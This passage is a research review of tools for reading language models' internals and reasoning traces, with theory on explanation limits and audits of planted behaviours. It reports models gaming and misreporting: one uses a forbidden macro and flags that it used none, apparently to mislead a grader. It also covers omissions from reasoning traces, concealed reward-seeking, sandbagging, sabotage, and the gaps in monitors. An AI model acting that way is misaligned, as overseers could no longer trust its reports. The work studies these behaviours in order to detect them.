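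The reconstruction is also incomplete. In the experiments on Gemma-2-2B and similar models, trained autoencoders accounted for about 85% of the variance in the activations. The missing 15% may still matter, because the loss measures the size of an error and not its effect on the model's output. A concept that appears rarely adds little to the average error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it. This is a concern for overseers looking for rare misbehaviour.

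### Doubts about sparse autoencoders, and the replies

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding probes built on sparse autoencoder features to a choice of standard probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. These features should make good inputs for probes if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, so the researchers tested them on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They simulated a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation data, first from five standard kinds and then from a set that also includes the autoencoder probes. The practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for only 14 datasets.

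The researchers expected features to help more when data was poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped some of the labels, but autoencoders had no meaningful advantage under any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

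Feature labels helped explain one of these failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features. One was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but another seemed to respond to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature slightly improved the probe on the new texts.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right directions at all. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as happens in real models, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

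They then compared ordinary autoencoders for real models with restricted versions, in which they fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for feature interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. A readable label and a good benchmark score are therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder learned anything from training. However, one of the restricted versions is less restricted than it sounds, because its directions need only keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, and such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature.

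*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports another disappointing result from Anthropic. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help AI agents investigate a model with a planted behaviour.

The main argument for keeping sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues contrast them with probes on this point, but count the resources needed to train an autoencoder and label its features as a drawback. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as valuable and introduces a new variant, though it presents its contents as preliminary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still use the features to check claims produced by other tools, including through circuit tracing. They add that an autoencoder performs simple operations on an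 activation, which presumably makes it less likely than a language model to produce made-up content.

Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks, and they cite earlier work in which features helped to identify and remove bias from a classifier. When they tested autoencoders for discovery, the features revealed spurious correlations and faulty labels in their datasets, but simpler methods then found the same problems. An overseer who knows which property matters should therefore start with a probe. An overseer without a specific suspicion can use a feature as a lead, but it needs the same steering tests as any other readout.

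### Language models that describe activations

Activation verbalizers try to skip the labelling step by having a language model describe an activation in words. In a method called Patchscopes, an investigator saves an activation from the target model and inserts it into a second run, often of the same model, with a prompt meant to draw out the activation's content ("The name of the city is"). This requires no training if both runs use the same model.

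Other verbalizers learn from questions and answers about activations. The training data might pair an activation from a conversation with the question "How does the assistant engage the user?", where a hidden instruction in the conversation determines the right answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added classification tasks and prediction of the surrounding text. They report that this varied training helped the resulting models, called activation oracles, answer new kinds of question. In one example, the target model had to hint at the word "tree" in a game without saying it, and the oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game from the activations.

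A correct answer doesn't show that the verbalizer read anything beyond the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested verbalizers on factual questions, such as the currency of the country mentioned in a text. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, a trained verbalizer averaged 64% accuracy. The same model also scored 64% when given only the text and the question, without activations. Patchscopes scored 38%. The researchers then reconstructed the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were as accurate as the trained verbalizer's on most of the tasks.

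The researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food or drink, to separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's. The targets learned the facts, but both kinds of verbalizer scored zero when asked to read them from the activations. The researchers then taught the facts only to the verbalizer. The trained verbalizer gave the answers it had been taught 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute, although the target model knew nothing about these people. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so the lowest figures could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the higher ones. An investigator would have mistaken the verbalizer's own knowledge for the target's.

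These tests used models with about 8 billion weights and verbalizers older than the current ones, but the problem hasn't gone away. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can match an ideal one just by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. The paper tries to improve oracles with better conversational data and with activations from several layers and tokens at once. Questions can also suggest answers to an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes invented detailed explanations based on a cue in the question.

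### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders to produce descriptions without a question. The method uses two language models. A verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

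where AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The idea is that an explanation from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of what was in it.

Both models start as copies of the target model, and training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, reads snippets of text and describes the features a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the opposite. At this point the reconstructions typically account for 30–40% of the variance.
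2. The verbalizer writes explanations for new activations and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. This raises the figure to 60–80%.

The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The first stage keeps the text readable, but it also teaches the verbalizer to write in the style of Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, so an explanation may sound like a train of thought partly because those guesses did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases.

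The best evidence for the explanations comes from checks outside the autoencoder. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

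The researchers also used steering. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. The model then tended to end the next line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the results were incoherent. Because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the steering might just have made that word more likely.

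Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for an odd number while a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model to match, it gave more odd numbers, even though the edit contained no number to copy.

Individual claims are much less reliable than themes. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which can be compared with the text itself. Nobody knows how often the verbalizer invents claims about the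 model's state, such as that it "suspects a trick", because those can't be looked up.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that the training method causes part of this weakness because it never requires explanations to rule out false alternatives. He tested one publicly released autoencoder, using its reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor matched explanations to the right activation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. He then changed a single claim in each explanation, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The reconstructor favored the original over the altered version only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

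With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is compatible with both chance and a modest ability to tell the two apart. The test assumes that the original explanations were true. If some were already wrong on the altered claim, the test compared two falsehoods in those cases, which would pull the score towards 50%. Even so, a perfect score for matching explanations to activations is little evidence that a particular sentence is true.

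The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The method then generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so analysing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators have to choose which tokens to analyse, and they can miss the important ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and autoencoders for several open-weight models, which lets outsiders test the method, though the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, the company that makes it.

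### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who also studied Claude models, use a cheaper method that needs no second language model. They look for "verbalizable" representations, meaning directions that tend to make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the model's final layer:

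$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same position or any later one, and the average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. The derivatives form one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the software multiplies it by that layer's matrix, $J_\ell$, and then applies the model's final steps, which turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

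The logit lens, an older method, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the final steps directly. It works fairly well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones, where the model uses different directions for the same concepts. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output from its effect in a particular context.

Gurnee and colleagues told a model to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at later layers and "seven" at still later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby".

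The result of the swap isn't surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. A more informative test used concept representations that the researchers had obtained by another method. They split each representation into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. Swapping the first part brought the new answer into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, even though it held about 93% of the representation's variance. The lens therefore captures a small part of the activation that matters a lot for what the model can report.

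The lens's main limitation for oversight is that it can miss routine computations. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can do these without using the representations the lens reads, and they warn that a misaligned behaviour might become routine in the same way. The lens also shows only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The researchers recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review, but do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

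The lens can fabricate less than a verbalizer because it lists words instead of writing sentences, but someone has to decide how the words fit together. A readout containing "leverage" and "panic" could come from a model that is planning blackmail or from one that has recognised blackmail in the text it is reading. Researchers would have to swap or remove the directions for those words to find out which.

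Once someone has computed the matrices for a model, each readout takes very little computation. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia provides readouts for open models.

### Reasoning traces

The easiest readout to obtain is the model's reasoning trace, since the model already writes it and anyone can read it without special software. It is also the only readout covered here that an assessor can get with black-box access. But a trace is an output, unlike an activation, so training can change what the model writes in it without changing the computation that leads to the answer.

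One way to test whether a trace is faithful is to add a cue to the prompt, confirm that the cue changes the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. The odd-number experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is a simple version. Without the reward in the system prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. With the reward, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt. The researchers report that the experiment doesn't appear to replicate on the public version of the model, so an outside assessor with black-box access probably couldn't have confirmed it.

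Omissions also turned up in more realistic settings:

- The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool for running code, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Circuit tracing supported the explanation that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool.
- During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions had forbidden, and added a flag to its code stating that it had used none. The natural language autoencoder described this as a way to mislead a grader. Nothing in the model's written output mentioned a grader.
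- Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, although the calculations in its reasoning trace consistently came to 24.

An outsider could spot the problem in the last example from the trace alone, but would need the record of the tool's output in the arithmetic example. The claim about the grader depends on the autoencoder's reading of the activations, which might be wrong.

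These are selected cases, so they show that traces can leave out important things but not how often they do. The closest thing to a rate comes from a comparison across 16 tests. On seven of them, the autoencoder's explanations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised the test in more than 5% of transcripts, while none of the transcripts mentioned it. That figure is uncalibrated and is affected by the autoencoder's errors. It also measures only one kind of omission in one model, so it isn't a general rate of faithfulness.

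In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, however, the written text revealed more often than the autoencoder did that the model had recognised the test. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each response, and the autoencoder often found no sign of recognition even in tokens next to the written remark. A trace can therefore contain evidence that a sample of activations misses, and a suspicious remark in one is worth following up. A trace without such remarks is much weaker evidence, because a model can be influenced by something it doesn't write down.

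An assessor who receives only traces can still run cue tests. The assessor adds a suggestion from the user or an irrelevant detail to half of the prompts, then counts how often the trace mentions it when the answer changes. This measures how often traces omit an influence without the developer's help, but only for the influences the assessor chose to add.

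## What theory says about relying on explanations

A tool that reads a model's internals is useful to an investigator only if it adds to what they have already learned from seeing the model's answers and asking for its reasons. One theorem limits how much it can add. Others concern what an attribution reveals about a model's behaviour, and what an outsider can check when the explanation comes from a company with a stake in the outcome.

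### How much a white-box readout can add

Suppose an investigator wants to predict whether the bank's model will recommend a new applicant for a loan. Let $X$ be the new application and $Y$ the model's answer, yes or no. The investigator has a transcript $D$ of earlier applications and answers, and an explanation $V$ that the model gave when asked. She may also have the output $W$ of a white-box tool. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the evidence in brackets (and $X$), Zhong and colleagues prove that

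$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average, for someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

If the tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. For example, suppose the investigator puts the probability of a "yes" at 50% after seeing the transcript and the model's explanation, and the tool moves it to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. This adds 0.0201 nats and raises her accuracy from 50% to 60%, very close to the limit.

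But information doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose she starts out 70% confident in "yes" and the tool moves her confidence to 60% or 80%, again equally often. This adds 0.024 nats, slightly more than before, but her best guess is "yes" every time, so her accuracy stays at 70%.

The proof starts from the best predictor, which always picks the likelier answer. Its accuracy is therefore ½ plus the average distance from ½ of the probability it assigns to either answer. The tool can increase that distance only by changing the probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits how much a given amount of information can change it on average. The theorem assumes nothing about how the model or the tool works, but it requires the answer to have only two possible values. The limit is uninformative when $I$ is above 0.5 nats, because it then allows a gain of 50 points or more, and nobody normally knows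 $I$ for a real model.

The theorem compares predictors that make perfect use of their evidence, which real investigators don't. A tool that only repeats what a careful reader could have worked out from the transcript adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it may still help an investigator who missed it. Rereading the transcript might provide the same help with less effort.

An apparent gain from a tool can also come from better questioning. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. Suppose an engineer's tool highlights surnames, so she asks the model about them, and it readily answers that it marks down foreign ones. Her predictions improve, while those of a colleague who has no tool and never asked about surnames do not. The colleague could have asked the same question without the tool, so the comparison overstates what the tool contributed. Once $V$ contains the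 rule, the tool adds nothing and the bound is zero.

A fair comparison therefore gives both investigators the same transcript and the same explanation from the model, but gives only one of them the tool's output. In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues gave the same transcript to all their investigators, which were AI agents. Some agents also received a tool's output and others the model's explanation, but none received both. The researchers also varied whether the model's explanations were faithful, absent or misleading. With a fixed transcript, investigators can't use a tool to help decide what to ask next, which is one of its benefits.

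### Why an attribution can fail to predict behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that an applicant who has been turned down cannot in general use SHAP or Integrated Gradients to learn what would happen if her circumstances changed. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

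An example with a single input shows the problem. Suppose a repayment model uses only income, the applicant earns £40,000, and the baseline consists of two people who earn £20,000 and £60,000. Completeness then fixes the score for income as the output at £40,000 minus the average of the outputs at £20,000 and £60,000. Here are three possible models, each of which follows straight lines between the incomes shown:

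| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| £35,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| £40,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £45,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| £60,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Score for income** | **+0.2** | **+0.2** | **−0.2** |

Income has the same score in models A and B, but a pay rise to £45,000 would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C have the same output at every income between £35,000 and £45,000, yet their income scores have opposite signs. The score depends on the model's outputs at £20,000 and £60,000, which don't affect whether the pay rise would help her.

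Now suppose someone tries to tell from the score alone whether the output rises or falls with income near £40,000. On seeing +0.2, he answers "falls" with some probability $h$. He is then right about model A with probability $1-h$ and about model B with probability $h$. These sum to 1 whatever he does, just as they would if he tossed a coin. The general theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

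where specificity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict among models that behave in the first way, and sensitivity is the lowest among models that behave in the second.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary over an interval around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include cases outside that interval. Second, the set of possible models must include models that combine any given behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

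The theorem concerns the worst case. Someone who knew that the output of the bank's model always rises with income would not need to guess. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in ordinary networks, none of them language models, trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions showed which way to move an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but no method did much better on the images.

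Attribution can fail even for simple models when their inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves that attribution can work for these functions if the method scores the group as a whole instead of each feature separately.

### Weaker claims that survive

Attributions are reliable for some models and some questions. If a model is linear, most standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a change in an input, as long as the change is small enough.

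How small is small enough depends on the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that could have produced a decision to a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random noise. If the bank's model could be any smooth function, the gradient at £40,000 is not informative, because the function can bend sharply right after that point. If the bank also guarantees that the slope changes only slowly, the gradient reveals something about the model's output at £41,000. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

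Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should disclose more than an explanation of a single decision. A developer could state how simple or stable its model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for everyone whose data is close to the applicant's. An outsider with access to the model could then test the guarantee.

Repeated queries to the model can also succeed where attributions fail. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the input. To find out whether a feature matters, an investigator tries $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$ and looks for a change of more than $\varepsilon$ in the output. This never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

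$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features that can change together, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The method therefore suits an investigator who suspects a few particular inputs, but searching every combination of words in a long prompt would be infeasible.

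### When the explained party chooses the explanation

The discussion so far has assumed that the person computing the explanation wants it to be right. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this assumption is usually false where the law requires explanations. An engineer debugging a model can try several methods and keep whichever one leads her to the fault, but a bank that has turned down an applicant has a reason to prefer an explanation the applicant can't contest.

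The argument starts from what explanations are for. An applicant might use one to challenge a bank's decision, improve her next application, or decide whether to trust the bank. Each use requires the explanation to be true. But a complex model's decision generally has no single true reason, and when explanations conflict, nothing independent of the methods that produced them settles which is correct. The model's owner can therefore influence what the explanations show, even when every number in them is accurate.

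A witness in court is different, because there is a fact about what the witness saw. Bordt and colleagues add that people usually come to trust an expert over many exchanges, and false explanations would eventually damage the expert's reputation. An applicant, however, may deal with the bank only once.

Their experiments show how much room this leaves for choosing an explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income €10,000 higher. On a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, and the bank has to tell the applicant only one of them.

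These experiments used tables of data about people, and the argument concerns explanations that the owner supplies for single decisions. The argument applies less directly to an outside assessor who runs experiments on a model's activations.

Regulators could also reduce the owner's freedom by specifying the explanation method and its settings in advance. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how an owner could prove that it had complied. The owner first commits cryptographically to one model for all applicants. With each explanation, it then provides a zero-knowledge proof that the specified method produced the explanation from that model. The applicant can check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

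This prevents the owner from switching models or methods later, but it doesn't make the agreed method informative. The owners of models A and B could both prove they had correctly computed a score of +0.2, and the applicant still wouldn't know whether a pay rise would help.

### Checking supplied explanations from outside

Applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check whether they fit together. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many they would need. It treats an explanation as a region $R_x$ around the applicant $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside it. For example, the bank might claim that its model turns down everyone who earns less than £35,000 and has spent under two years in their job. The error of the explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the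 rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

If the model accepts 10% of the people in the bank's example, the error is 10%. The auditor wants to estimate what share of all explanations has an error above a chosen threshold.

Auditing is difficult because the auditor sees only a random sample of applicants. If one applicant in 10,000 falls inside a region, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one such person, which is too few to estimate the error. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of applicants needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region. If the sample is too small, every auditing procedure has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and some set of explanations. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a sample proportional to $1/\lambda$,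 so the size of the smallest region is the main obstacle.

Regions can become extremely small when a model has many inputs. In a constructed example with $d$ inputs, a linear explanation either has an error of at least one in six or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, which is less than one person in a billion when there are 20 inputs. This trade-off may be less severe in real data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit some explanations of models with few inputs. Their theorems don't cover Shapley values, which don't define a region. A low error also doesn't show that an explanation is honest, since an accurate rule can still mislead in other ways.

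An auditor with a limited budget must also decide which claims to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of a prompt influenced their answer. A verifier replaces one part several times, measures how often the answer changes, and penalises the squared difference between the report and the measurement. If the verifier spends most of its budget on the parts that the model reports as important, it rewards the model for under-reporting.

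Suppose replacing a surname changes the answer half the time, so the truthful report is 0.5, and the verifier tries three replacements. The measured share will differ from 0.5 by chance, so a truthful report has an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083 per check. The verifier does not check a report of zero, so that report has no penalty. If the verifier instead checks surnames with a fixed probability, regardless of the report, a report of zero has an average penalty of 0.333 per check and the truthful report is better.

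The verifier can still make some use of the reports. Zhang and colleagues prove that reserving part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report makes truthful reporting better than reporting nothing. Five commercial language models followed these incentives when the researchers told them the payoffs, but this doesn't show that models respond to unstated incentives. The same reasoning plausibly applies to companies. If outside assessors examine only the risks that a developer flags, the developer has a reason to flag fewer.

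### What independent access changes

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the owner's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. In the bank example, the examiner can run the surname test. Because she designs the test herself, the bank's choice of explanation method no longer matters.

Because she can choose inputs, she can also avoid the $1/\lambda$ problem for any particular explanation by writing applications that fall inside the region instead of waiting for them to arrive. About 400 would be enough to estimate the error to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however rare such applicants are. The applications must be realistic, though, and the result covers only that explanation.

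Checking a claim about the whole population takes more data, but the owner can run some of the evaluations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the auditor collects a number of records proportional to $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the size of the discrepancy to be detected. The owner runs the model on all of them, and the procedure lets the auditor catch false claims about the results while running the model on a number of records proportional to only $1/g$. Detecting a discrepancy of one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 records but only 100 evaluations by the auditor, ignoring constant factors.

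Full access to the model, code and training data allows more powerful tests, but it doesn't produce a correct explanation where none exists. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner would still struggle to show that one reasonable choice of model or training data was wrong and another right.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. A general explanation tool is designed to lose as little information as possible overall, so it mostly describes the model's average behaviour. They show that the regulator does better with a tool aimed at the point on which the lender's interests differ from the public's, such as racial disparities. They also find that requiring simple, fully transparent models is inefficient if the conflict of interest is limited and the best predictions need a complex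 model. Their data on consumer lending support this.

Querying a model may never reveal behaviour that appears only in circumstances the examiner can't recognise or reproduce. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves lower bounds on the error of black-box tests for such models. However, it constructs worst-case models and doesn't claim that ordinary training produces them. Its theorem about white-box access is also narrow, because it assumes that the hidden circumstance has only two states and that the examiner has samples from actual use.

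A white-box readout could help most with such a model, because the transcript contains no example of the hidden behaviour and the model's own explanation may omit it. Zhong and colleagues' bound would then allow a large gain, but it cannot show whether any existing tool achieves one.

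## Experiments with planted behaviours

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can add to an investigation. Measuring how much a tool actually adds requires an experiment. Experiments on ordinary models are hard to score, because nobody knows the true reason for a model's behaviour and so nobody can tell whether an investigator has found it.

Researchers train a known behaviour into a copy of a model, give the copy to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the investigators find it. Researchers call these test models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

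Researchers plant most behaviours by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples can be conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour (transcript training) or invented articles and reports that describe the model as having it (document training). A tool's benefit is an investigator's success rate with the tool minus the baseline, which is the success rate of the same kind of investigator without it. The benefit can be negative.

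### Human teams

Later studies build on a trial described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that grades answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques available. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

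The trial shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to compare kinds of access. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above 2.5%, and one failure is compatible with any rate below 97.5%. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, a team picked in advance would have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. Teams also differ in skill, and because they could combine techniques, a success doesn't show what any one tool contributed.

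Repeating the trial with the same people does not help, because they already know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten test models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, but it gives no detection rates because it had only one investigating team. Black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models. After the game, the researchers got promising results from sparse autoencoders and probes, but by then they knew which models were underperforming. They warn that the results are not strong evidence that these techniques would have won the game.

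AI agents can repeat an investigation as often as the budget allows, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) paired a person with an agent. The pair identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and explanation tools should matter most when behaviour is concealed.

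### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built enough test models to compare tools statistically. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on either transcripts or documents, then trained the models not to disclose it. For this second step, an automated attacker provoked a model into stating its behaviour, and another language model rewrote the revealing answers. Mild concealment training used only the rewritten answers. Strict concealment training also penalised the original answers, and the resulting models disclosed less. Combining the two planting methods with the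 two levels of concealment training gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. This standard is generous because a real overseer would have to check all ten. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, so each tool's overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

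With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three tools that helped most don't use the model's internals:

- Text completion gives the model a fragment of plain text to continue, outside the chat format.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

When the agent operated these tools by itself, they made no difference (success rates of 34.5–35.0%). When a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results, the rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. An assessor can do this without the model's weights, but needs more control over the input format than an ordinary chat window gives.

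The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. After mild concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but left it at about 34% on transcript-trained ones. After strict concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Honesty steering, which adds a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

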